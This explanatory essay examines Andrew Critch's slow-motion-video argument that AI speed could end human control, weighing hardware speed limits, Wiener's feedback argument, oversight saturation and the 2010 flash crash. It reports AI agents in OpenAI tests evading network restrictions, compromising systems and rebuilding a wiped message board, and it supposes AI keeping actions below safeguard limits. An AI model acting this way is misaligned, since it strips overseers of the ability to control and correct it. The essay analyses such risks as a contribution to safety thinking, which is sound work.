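# Andrew Critch's slow-motion video argument about AI speed and human control

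## What Critch's post says and what it asks the reader to picture

"Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps" is a short post that the AI researcher Andrew Critch published on June 14, 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. An intuition pump, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a thought experiment built to bring out an intuitive judgement. Critch argues that computers may come to think so much faster than people that humanity could die out in many different ways. He recommends showing doubters a slow-motion film of commuters to help them picture how humans might look to a much faster mind.

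Critch has a doctorate in mathematics from UC Berkeley and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. When he wrote his forum biography, he was running a company called Encultured AI and spending about a day a week as a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

### The trouble with telling one story

By 2022 Critch had spent about twelve years arguing to people inside and outside academia that AI could cause human extinction. They often asked him for a single story of how it would happen. When he gave one, the listener would think of a way to avoid that particular story and go back to believing there was no risk, at least until Critch came up with another. Some people eventually noticed how many stories there were and concluded that the danger was high.

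Suppose the story has an AI escaping through an internet connection, and the listener proposes cutting the cable. That may be a good proposal, but it deals with only one route, and the listener has drawn a conclusion about all of them. If there were ten independent routes and people had a 95 percent chance of blocking each, their chance of blocking all ten would be only about 60 percent. The listener can still reasonably ask why anyone should believe in the other nine, and Critch wanted to answer that without telling nine more stories.

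So he now opens with a general statement and saves the stories for when they're needed. He says much of the risk arises simply because humans are extremely slow. Transistors, the switches in a computer chip, can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, so digital minds might eventually run 10 million times faster than human ones. (The figure apparently comes from dividing a chip's billion steps a second by a neuron's hundred.) To such a mind, the people around it would look like stationary objects when it had decisions to make. Critch adds that this holds whether one central AI or a whole economy of AIs makes the decisions, so a single statement can cover many stories.

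Then he shows the film, tells the listener that it slows people down by "only around 100x", and pauses for about 30 seconds while they watch. An anonymous friend gave him the idea.

After the film, Critch asks the listener to imagine a year in which things turn out fine for humanity while AI systems all over the world decide and act 10 million times faster than people do. For them the year amounts to 10 million years of subjective time, meaning the time a human would need to do the same amount of thinking. Humans are "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" by comparison, and an AI could take them apart for biofuel or carbon atoms if it started building a machine to do so. Critch expects listeners who picture this to start seeing unprompted how a digital civilization could end up with no humans in it. He points out that human civilization shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects.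 His impression, from trying this approach on about 30 people, is that it persuades them better than any single story.

A speed ratio is how many times faster one mind or process runs than another. A ratio of 10 million is hard to imagine. One human second would contain about 116 days of subjective time for the AI, and a person who took five seconds to answer a question would keep it waiting for about a year and a half. No film can show that difference, and Critch doesn't claim that his does.

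### The film and its real speed

The film belongs to *Stainless*, a series by the Hungarian photographer Adam Magyar. Magyar stood inside subway trains as they pulled into Grand Central in New York, Alexanderplatz in Berlin and Shinjuku in Tokyo, and recorded the people waiting on the platform. A report on the series by the public radio program The World (2015) included the clip Critch links to. The clip is probably from the Grand Central film, because a commenter on the post gives its length as 120 seconds, and *A Photographer Who Tinkers With Time* (2014), in the science magazine Nautilus, presents a two-minute excerpt from that film.

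The camera glides along a row of people who hardly move. Samek Gallery's *Adam Magyar's "Stainless" now on view* (2014) tells visitors that the New York film looks at first like a pan across a still photograph, until lights flicker, hair blows and children run through. Critch's clip is stiller than that description suggests. One commenter looked for movement and found a man's hand moving 45 seconds in. There is no music. Magyar told It's Nice That, in *Calling all commuters! Check out this slow-mo video of a high-speed train*, that he used the sound of the train, stretched to the same rate as the picture.

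Critch gives no source for "around 100x", and a commenter asked for one. Published figures suggest a little over half that. Magyar shot about 1,300 frames per second, according to both Nautilus and The World, and cinema film normally runs at 24, so the footage is slowed about 54 times. The running time is consistent with this. Nautilus reports that about a dozen seconds on the platform became almost 11 minutes of film, and the New Museum's listing for *Stainless, 42 Street* gives the exact length as 10 minutes 49 seconds, which is 12 seconds slowed 54 times. A blog post, *The aesthetics of sloooooow motion photography*, cites a figure of 56 from Joshua Hammer's magazine profile of Magyar, *Einstein's Camera* (2014).

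The commenter who questioned the 100 arrived at 26 instead. The video's own information gave a playback rate of 50 frames per second, and 1,300 divided by 50 is 26. The playback rate seems to be right, since FFOTO's *42nd Street, New York*, a gallery's sales page, also lists the film at 50. But the division works only if every frame in the file is a different frame from the camera. An editor can put 25-frame footage into a 50-frame file by showing each frame twice, and in that case the slowdown would be 52. Whether Magyar did so is unclear. The length of the scene is better evidence:

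| Slowdown | Where the figure comes from | Platform time in a film of 10 min 49 s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Critch's estimate | 6.5 seconds |
| 56 | The profile of Magyar | 11.6 seconds |
| 54 | 1,300 frames per second, played at 24 | 12 seconds |
| 26 | 1,300 frames per second, played at 50 | 25 seconds |

Magyar's scene lasted about 12 seconds, which rules out the first and last rows. The commenter's second reason for preferring a slowdown of 26 was that 100 would mean the train stopped too quickly. If the clip runs for 120 seconds, the train would have stopped in 1.2 seconds at a slowdown of 100, compared with 4.6 seconds at 26. This assumes that the clip shows the whole stop, which a two-minute excerpt from an 11-minute film may not.

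Critch therefore overstated the slowdown by nearly a factor of two. If anything, the mistake weakens his case, because people already look like statues when slowed by a factor of 54.

### Turning the knobs

Dennett coined "intuition pump" in 1980, in a reply to John Searle's Chinese room. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Most readers feel that the man understands nothing, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Dennett thought the story persuaded readers because it drew their attention to some details and away from others. He did not object to intuition pumps as such, and in 2013 he filled a book, *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, with examples, many of them his own. His advice was to "turn the knobs" of a thought experiment by changing one detail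 at a time and seeing whether the intuition survives. If it disappears when a seemingly minor detail changes, the intuition depended on that detail.

Much of the stillness in Magyar's film comes from its subjects, commuters waiting for a train, who barely move even at normal speed. Slowed 54 times, a person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers about 2.6 centimetres every second, which is slow but clearly visible. A film of a busy kitchen at the same setting would show much more movement. One commenter suggested that Critch use a different clip, apparently the Berlin one, in which a girl runs along the platform, because viewers could then tell how much Magyar had slowed the footage.

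At a slowdown of 10 million times, Magyar's 12 seconds would take nearly four years to watch, and the walker would advance about 12 millimetres per subjective day, roughly as fast as a vigorous shoot grows. "Plant-like" is close to literally true at that speed, but not at the film's slowdown of 54 times, or at 100. The film and the sentence that follows it therefore describe situations about 185,000 times apart, and a listener who finds the film convincing can easily extend that conviction to the sentence. For anyone who thinks AI systems will run about 100 times faster than people, the film is the more accurate picture, and the comparison to rocks does not fit.

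The camera was on a train moving at close to 30 miles per hour, according to Nautilus, which on screen becomes a steady drift of about 25 centimetres per second. The viewer floats past a frozen crowd and feels free to go anywhere in it, but that feeling comes from the train's motion, not the camera's frame rate. With the same camera on a tripod, the viewer would spend 11 minutes looking at the same spot, far quicker than everybody on the platform but unable to do anything about them. Fast perception makes machines seem slower along with people, though the moving camera hides this. At a ratio of 10 million, the train would also seem almost frozen, moving some 12 centimetres per subjective day.

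The last thing that can vary is how the viewer feels about the people on the platform. Magyar wanted something close to the opposite of indifference. Viewing NYC's *Watch This Hypnotic Video of NYC Subway Commuters Waiting for Train* quotes him calling his commuters "living sculptures", and he told *It's Nice That* that he finds them beautiful and people in general fragile. The writer at Nautilus noticed the crease around a mouth and the wisps of someone's hair. The suggestion that a fast observer would see these people as raw material comes entirely from what Critch says after the film.

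### The argument in four premises

Critch wrote a guide to a conversation and did not set his reasoning out in steps. The following reconstruction is not in his words, but it separates claims that the film tends to run together:

1. AI systems will think far faster than humans.
2. Faster thinking will let them act on the world far faster.
3. Humans will then be unable to notice and correct what goes wrong in time.
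4. Such systems may give humans as little regard as humans give plants.

The conclusion is that many routes lead to extinction, so that blocking one story does not remove the risk.

Critch states the first premise openly, but more cautiously than it is worded here. He says it is possible that digital minds will eventually run at such speeds. He hardly states the second premise, which depends on the word "actions" in his request to the listener, where AI technology is making "decisions and actions" 10 million times faster. One commenter picked out that phrase and asked whether the actions would really keep pace. The film conveys the third premise best, because it is hard to imagine those commuters jumping in to stop anything. The fourth comes from the comparison with plants and insects at the end.

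The conclusion needs both the third and fourth premises. Fast systems that cared about people might look after them well, even though nobody could correct them. If the systems were careless but worked at a human pace, they would do damage, but people would see it happening and could step in. On this argument, extinction becomes likely when the systems don't care about people and people can't intervene. The second premise connects the speed of a chip to that inability, since an AI that thought quickly but couldn't act quickly would leave people plenty of time.

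This structure also explains why Critch expects the argument to survive when listeners think of ways to block individual stories. He is pointing to a cause that the stories share, and blocking one story, for example by cutting a cable, leaves that cause in place. But a single remedy can sometimes address a shared cause. A rule that AI systems must wait for a person's approval before any irreversible step would, if it held, block many of the stories at once. Critch does not discuss measures of that kind.

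## How much faster AI could think than humans

Critch's first premise is that AI systems will think far faster than people, and he puts the difference at a factor of 10 million. Several of his commenters thought this much too high. The figure is correct as a comparison between parts of a chip and parts of a brain, but it is harder to settle whether it is any guide to how fast a whole AI system could think.

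### Where the 10 million comes from

When a reader of the post asked for a citation, a commenter explained that the figure comes from dividing a chip's billion clock ticks per second by a neuron's hundred firings per second, which gives ten million.

The chip's speed is easy to state, but the neuron's depends on how precisely one would have to time the brain's signals to reproduce what it does. The commenter guessed that timing them to a hundredth of a second would probably be enough, give or take a factor of ten, but mentioned that the cells that locate sounds respond to differences of a few microseconds. Another commenter put the fastest neurons at about 1,000 firings a second and the median neuron at one. With those rates, the ratio could be anywhere from a million to a billion.

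The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published the same figure eight years earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human abilities. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom expects digital minds to have components that are 10 million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. He uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that does what a human mind does, but much faster. He distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller minds, and from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't.

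Bostrom's illustrations use lower ratios. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation, a software copy of a brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would watch a friend's teacup fall for several hours. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, so the fall would seem to last about 75 minutes, not several hours.

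The definition is about whole minds, but the 10 million is about components. Critch's post goes from one to the other without an argument.

### Clock speed, serial speed and throughput

Clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, about a billion for the chip in the calculation above. Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that must happen one after another. A language model produces words one at a time, each depending on the words before it, so its serial speed is how fast words appear for one reader. Throughput is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel. A company that serves a thousand customers at once, at 50 words a second each, has a throughput of 50,000 words a second, but each customer still gets only 50 words a second.

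Critch's request to imagine an AI living through 10 million years in one year concerns serial speed. In January 2024 the researcher Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that clock speed is a poor guide to serial speed. He considered graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that ran most AI models at the time. One tick of a GPU's clock lasts about a billionth of a second, which is too short to do anything useful. Fetching data from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, Nvidia's A100 chip needed about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds.

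A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has to wait for the one below it. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two multiplications each:

100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds

Each token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word, would take 20 milliseconds, or 20 million ticks of the chip's clock. The model could therefore produce about 50 tokens a second in sequence, which Erdil described as not far from human reading speed. The chip could work on many other requests at the same time, but this would raise only its throughput, not the speed of each response.

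Erdil concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that throughput was the better thing to compare. He used an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's H100 chip could do roughly as many, but it draws 700 watts and the brain uses 20. A commenter objected that this estimate describes how much arithmetic it takes to simulate a brain, and that a machine might reach the same thoughts with far less.

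The same commenter pointed out that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a programmer writes. Erdil replied that he thought AIs could be faster than people, but not 10 million times faster, and that the quality of the output had to count. He gave another critic two examples that show how much the ratio depends on the task. A fast typist writes about one word a second and a model about 20, but a computer multiplies large whole numbers at least 10 billion times faster than a person.

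### How fast models run in 2026

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second was for ordinary GPUs, and other chips have since run models much faster. Gwern Branwen's essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) cites a test in which hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras ran a mid-sized model at 1,500 tokens a second. VentureBeat (2026) reported that in May 2026 Cerebras ran a much bigger model, Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens a second, 23 times as fast as the median cloud provider. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In August OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second.

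Ordinary service is much slower. In early November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a ranking by an independent testing company, gave these speeds for leading models at high reasoning settings and for the two fastest models on the list:

| Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 |
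| Celeris-1 | 1,581 |

The first four are less than twice as fast as Erdil's estimate from nearly three years before. The last two had no score on the company's intelligence index, so the table doesn't show how much quality, if any, they give up for their speed.

None of these figures measures how fast a model thinks. Leading models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much reasoning they do. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page shows the model producing between 45 and 49 tokens a second at all five settings. On the lowest setting it took 3.1 minutes per task and scored 43 on the index, and on the highest it took 19.2 minutes and scored 57. Its speed in tokens is therefore about the same at both settings, but it finishes tasks about six times faster at the lowest, with worse results. By late November Artificial Analysis had changed the speed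 measure on its main leaderboard from tokens per second to minutes per task. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, took 41.5 minutes.

Faster tokens also don't speed up a whole job by the same factor. Cerebras tested the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on office tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, and it finished them 5.6 times faster than the normal version. Cerebras sells fast chips, so it had good reason to publish a large number. OpenAI's 750 tokens a second is at least ten times the ordinary speed of the similar GPT-6.1 Sol. If the tokens in this test came ten times faster, then about 9 percent of the original time was spent on something else, perhaps opening files or running programs. In that case, even instant tokens would make the job only about 11 times faster.

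Calculating a speed ratio also requires a figure for human speed, and there is no agreed one. Measured against Erdil's typist, the four leading models in the table are roughly 27 to 38 times faster than a human. A commenter in a later debate put the brain's rate at 10 tokens a second, a figure attributed to the forecast *AI 2027*. Against that rate, the models are only 7 to 9 times faster. The special hardware is somewhere between 75 and 600 times faster than a human.

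Another commenter on Erdil's post suggested a better comparison, using only tasks that both the machine and the person can do, because speed is meaningless on a problem the system can't solve. On such tasks, the commenter estimated that the language models of the time were 10 to 100 times as fast as humans. Machines are sometimes slower, though. Erdil recalled that in 1997 a chess program on a home computer could match the best human players only if it had vastly more time than they did.

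### How high the ratio could go

Critch's claim was about what might eventually be possible, so current speeds don't settle it. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil by describing a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in the network, much as a brain has a separate synapse for each. For a network the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion connections, the machine would need about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as an H100 has. The engineer estimated that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain.

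Erdil replied that a chip with 10<sup>15</sup> such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, so light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second, 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as a single chip, and that clusters of small chips could each handle one layer, so signals would travel only short distances. But the engineer also doubted that anyone would build such a machine, because owners would earn more from the same silicon by having many users share a slower one. That seems a good reason to expect AI's speed advantage over humans to stay far below the physical limit as long as people are paying for the hardware.

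Branwen thinks current designs could be made much faster. The essay's suggestions include programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorter chains of reasoning, smaller models, and chips with one model's parameters wired in permanently. Branwen "wouldn't be surprised" if all of these together cut the time for a small programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, a further factor of 150. Some of the gain would come from drastically shrinking the model. Running ten copies and keeping the best result is meant to recover the lost quality. Nobody has built this, and Branwen doubts that anyone will need complicated programs so quickly.

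Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more cautious version of Critch's division in their 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allowed 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one neural spike. A chip that performs a billion operations a second could then do the work of a million spikes in sequence each second. A fast neuron fires 100 times a second, so the chip would be 10,000 times faster. Their estimate was for existing hardware, and they expected better designs to raise it.

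Online critics called the passage an "egregious error" and "utterly false". On LessWrong, one of them said that AIs would probably run a good deal faster than people, but that comparing transistors with neurons was an invalid way to show it. The critic withdrew the objection after a defender of the book argued from power density, the power a material uses per unit of volume. Chip designers usually use extra power to run the clock faster. The defender roughly estimated that silicon has about 10,000 times the brain's power density, and concluded that a machine that could run the brain's methods at all could soon run them much faster.

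Someone else thought the critic had conceded too easily. A neuron has about 1,000 synapses, each doing some arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation takes many transistors, so a spike might take far more than 1,000 operations, possibly billions. The defender replied that the 1,000 refers to steps in sequence, regardless of how many transistors each step uses. A multiplication takes around eight clock ticks, which leaves time for 125 in a row. This seems right as far as it goes, because synapses work in parallel and a chip with enough circuits could do the same.

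Power density is a less convincing basis for the number. A commenter under Erdil's post had made the same argument in 2024 and got 100,000, assuming a chip one millimetre thick, so the estimate varies tenfold with the assumptions. The argument also leaves out efficiency. On Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much energy as a brain for the same amount of arithmetic. Dividing by 35 reduces the two estimates to about 300 and 3,000, and even those would require cooling a solid, brain-sized block of chips.

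A third participant tried to calculate the ratio directly, using the example of 7,000 neurons, all connected to one another, that exchange one round of signals in a hundredth of a second. According to this commenter, an H100 would need a millisecond to do the same, making it only ten times faster. But the calculation multiplies two grids of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers, while one round of signals requires multiplying one such grid by a list of 7,000 numbers, which takes 1/7,000 of the arithmetic. Delays would then limit the chip's speed more than arithmetic would. At Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, a chip could complete at most about 2,200 rounds in the time the neurons take for one.

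All these estimates assume the machine copies the brain step by step, and an AI that works differently could need fewer steps or more. For hardware like today's, they suggest speeds hundreds or low thousands of times human speed, somewhat below Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000. A speedup of ten million would require purpose-built machines even faster than the engineer's.

### Three ratios compared

An ordinary human reaction takes about 0.2 seconds, and an ordinary walking pace is 1.4 metres per second. To a faster mind they would look like this:

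| Speed ratio | A human reaction lasts | A walking person appears to move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 seconds | 1.4 cm per second |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 0.14 mm per second |
| 10 million | 23 days | 1.2 cm per day |

Critch's comparison with plants fits the last row but fails for an AI thinking at 10,000 times human speed. To that AI, the walker would seem to move about as fast as the tip of an 8-centimetre minute hand, which is too slow to notice at a glance but covers half a metre in an hour.

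The commenter who most directly disputed a speed ratio of 10 million wrote that running a program that picks out objects in video at 60 frames a second was already hard on 2022 hardware, and that dangerous AIs would presumably be much larger programs. The same commenter found a ratio of 100 "totally plausible", especially for someone willing to pay for 100 times the energy, and thought Critch's argument would mostly still work at that ratio. Another commenter expected future AI hardware to become more like the brain and so lose much of its advantage in serial speed.

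A third commenter ruled out running a whole mind 10 million times faster because of the heat, but added that an AI wouldn't need to. It could train a small, fast program to handle urgent tasks and leave the rest to its slower main system. Flies have tiny brains, but they can dodge human hands because they react so quickly. A ratio in the millions is therefore easiest to believe for simple reactions, while Critch's scenario, in which one human year lasts 10 million years for AI, requires that ratio for everything a civilization thinks about.

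## Whether faster thinking means loss of human control

Critch's second premise is that faster thinking will let AI systems act on the world far faster, and his third is that people will then be unable to correct problems in time. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), argued for the third premise decades before Critch's post, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

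### Wiener's argument and the timing condition

Wiener gave the example of a car, which may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and braked. Even if the brakes work perfectly, the driver needs time to use them.

Wiener described human action as feedback: people watch the results of what they do and correct course. This can fail even when people have the power to stop a machine, because they may not know that they should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients have working muscles but can't stand up because they can't feel their body's position. If a machine handles information faster than its owner can follow, the owner may have a working off switch but learn too late that they should use it.

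A machine doesn't have to be fast for people to lose control of it, because the information they need can reach them too slowly. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production.

His conclusion was about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody can interrupt them. People who use one had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. This is a severe requirement. A driver who had to plan every turn of the wheel before leaving home would crash.

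Wiener's argument amounts to a condition for staying in control:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

A driver at 50 kilometres an hour who takes a second to react needs about 28 metres to stop, so a wall 20 metres away is too close. At half the speed, about 10 metres is enough. Human control of an AI similarly depends on whether people can respond before the irreversible moment. The AI's thinking speed matters only if it brings that moment closer or delays the people trying to respond.

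People can take much longer to notice a problem than to react to it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when AI agents in internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, a two-month delay that the difference in speed between AI and humans doesn't explain.

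Humans can also lose control when agents take more actions than people can review. If a group of agents takes 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer can properly check 20, then 98 percent go unchecked, however slowly each agent thinks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and describes how it develops. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, repeated requests for approval wear them down, and eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), reviewers at AI companies then have to either approve work without properly checking it or hand the checking to more AI. So the volume of actions can overwhelm people even at speed ratios far below the ones Critch had in mind.

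### What faster thinking does not speed up

The main objection in the post's comments was to the second premise. One commenter accepted that AI would make decisions at least 100 times faster than people but denied that it would therefore do things 100 times faster. A drone does not fly or turn any faster because its controller thinks faster. Another commenter considered a military drone that normally waits for a human operator's approval before firing. An AI in full control could skip the wait, but the drone would still have to aim, change position, refuel, rearm, and be repaired.

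Machinery can be made faster, but kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so moving the same mass 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy. A one-kilogram robot hand moving at one metre per second carries half a joule. At 100 metres per second it carries 5,000 joules, more than most rifle bullets. At Critch's ratio of 10 million, the hand would have to travel at 3 percent of the speed of light. Smaller machines can be quicker because they have less mass to move, but his "actions 10 million times faster" can't include carrying anything across a room.

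The speed of light also limits how fast an AI can communicate. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which is 7.7 subjective days for an AI that thinks 10 million times as fast as a human. A question and its answer would take more than two subjective weeks. This delay would make a worldwide AI awkward to coordinate, but people have governed empires with slower mail, and copies of the AI in different places could act without consulting one another.

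Waiting for people takes far longer. If an AI needed a signature from someone who had gone home for the night, a 12-hour wait would last nearly 14,000 subjective years.

As with the office tasks that Cerebras tested, the gain for a whole job depends on how much of it is thinking:

| Share of the job that is thinking | Speedup of the whole job if thinking is 100 times faster | If thinking is 10 million times faster |
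|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 10 million times |

For a job that is half thinking, the disputed size of the speed ratio makes almost no difference. Work done entirely inside computers, such as writing software or trading shares, comes closest to the last row. The second premise is therefore plausible for that kind of work but badly wrong for building factories.

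### Replies to the objection

One reply was that the dependence on slow humans is "more worrying than reassuring". If waiting for people holds an AI system back, then systems that don't wait will have an advantage, and so will people who delegate more of their decisions. Competitors therefore have a reason to remove human approval, even though competition can't speed up physical machinery. Current practice offers some support for this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main attraction of AI agents, which is that they work on their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it from people.

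A fast system could also hold thousands of conversations at once and give each its full attention, even though each person would answer at the usual pace. Several commenters sketched ways an AI might gain power by acting through people in this way. Others replied that such plans would still depend on how quickly people think and act, and would give people chances to notice them.

The commenter who raised the objection had also suggested that people could keep their plans from a fast AI by meeting in person, away from electronics. Someone replied by comparing this to a war, or a contest between two firms, in which one side has a very secure meeting room but gets only four days for every year the other side gets, so the room hardly makes up for the lost time. (At a speed ratio of 100, a year for the fast side is 3.65 days for the slow side.)

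The analogy is fair about planning, but it leaves out that both firms may be waiting for the same deliveries. In that case, the extra days lead to better plans but not earlier shipments. Better plans can still affect the timing condition, because a system with plenty of time to think could make its early steps look harmless, so that people noticed only when little time was left. An AI that acts no faster than a person could therefore still be hard to stop.

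### Faster responses and slower institutions

A broader version of the argument appears in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page by the researcher Katja Grace and two colleagues. They argue that AI may bring very rapid change, that people need time to make better-than-random choices, and that events could become too fast for human choices to matter. If humans stop having a part in choosing the future, they argue, it is likely to be bad by human standards.

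"Speed" can mean four things here. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Developers may produce new AI systems faster than earlier technologies of similar importance. Those systems may in turn produce other technologies, such as weapons, faster. Finally, technology may change society faster than it used to. Critch's film illustrates only the first. The other three could happen even if no AI thought faster than a person, provided enough AIs worked at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues address the second when they propose that AI companies publish how long each system takes to build and how long it takes to check.

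Grace and her colleagues also list counterarguments. AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have, and deliberate steering may have contributed little to civilisation's survival so far. The argument would also justify worrying about many technologies that seem harmless, and anyone predicting something as rare as human extinction should have strong evidence. The counterargument most relevant to the timing condition is that AI will also help people detect dangers and respond to them faster. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that the pace at which humans can participate is not fixed. For example, an AI could save a security team a day of reading by sorting a thousand alerts and passing on the three that mattered.

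This is a good reply to the film, in which nobody on the platform has a fast machine to help them deal with the fast observer. It is less reassuring if the AI doing the checking has the same faults as the AI it checks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises this objection and adds that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. If a person has to make the final decision, that step also still takes human time. In a LessWrong reply to *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, an AI researcher accepted that people would probably be unable to react to a misaligned superintelligence that arrived very quickly, but wrote that speed is a spectrum and only its extreme end threatens extinction.

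In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that there are "speed limits" at each stage between inventing an AI method and its wide adoption, so the largest economic and social effects would take decades. They expected control to remain mainly with people and organisations.

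If they are right, there will usually be time to notice problems and respond. But the timing condition has to hold for the fastest serious harm, and the average pace of change is a poor guide to that. Someone making a poison wouldn't have to wait for clinical trials, as a company that wants to sell a drug legally does. Much of the delay they describe comes from rules and professional norms, which, unlike inertia and mass, slow down only the people who follow them. Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat such delays as permanent. They call them the starting point of analysis and want to know, for instance, whether drug testing could be made faster. They also want society to invest more in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which would lengthen the time until harm becomes irreversible.

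### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

By 2010 computers did much of the trading on US financial markets, too quickly for anyone to follow each trade. On May 6 of that year, prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in a joint report that autumn.

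At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, while the price fell 1.7 percent.

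At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, as it was programmed to do when a cascade of orders threatened to push the price too far. After the pause the price steadied and then began to climb. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also found that selling pressure eased during the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news caused the next crash.

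Nobody could have studied the market, decided to halt it and given the order in the 15 seconds before the pause. The people who designed the pause had decided long before, without the pressure of a crisis, when it should happen. The software only had to compare prices with a limit and stop trading. Slow controllers can therefore keep a fast process within bounds if they know beforehand what to look for and can build something fast enough to act on it. This is why Rosenbacke and colleagues cite trading halts as a model for AI.

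The crash gives less support to the idea that slow institutions will keep events slow. Markets took years to adopt computer trading, but once they had, prices fell within minutes. The institutions were still able to learn from the crash afterwards. In June the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five, as CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. The exchanges have continued to adjust their limits. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, a move of more than 3.5 percent within an hour now triggers a two-minute pause in overnight trading of US share-index futures.

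The five-second pause applied only to the E-Mini, and over the following minutes some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too sharply. Each firm had a sensible reason, but when they all stopped together, hardly anyone was left to trade at a normal price. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. That remedy depended on the harm being reversible, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that an AI agent's actions may be impossible to undo.

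### When the system works against the safeguard

Nobody had built the trading programs of 2010 to get past the pause. The exchange could also measure the danger with a single number, the price, and every E-Mini trade went through its computers. An AI system working against its safeguards might keep each action just below the limit or use a route that had no limit. At a speed ratio of 10 million, a five-second pause would give it the equivalent of another 19 months to think.

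The agents in OpenAI's tests were much slower than that, but they still got around an obstacle. They had been using a message board to communicate between test runs that were supposed to stay separate. OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service behind it, but within days of the tests restarting, the agents had made a new board. Rosenbacke and colleagues report a warning from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

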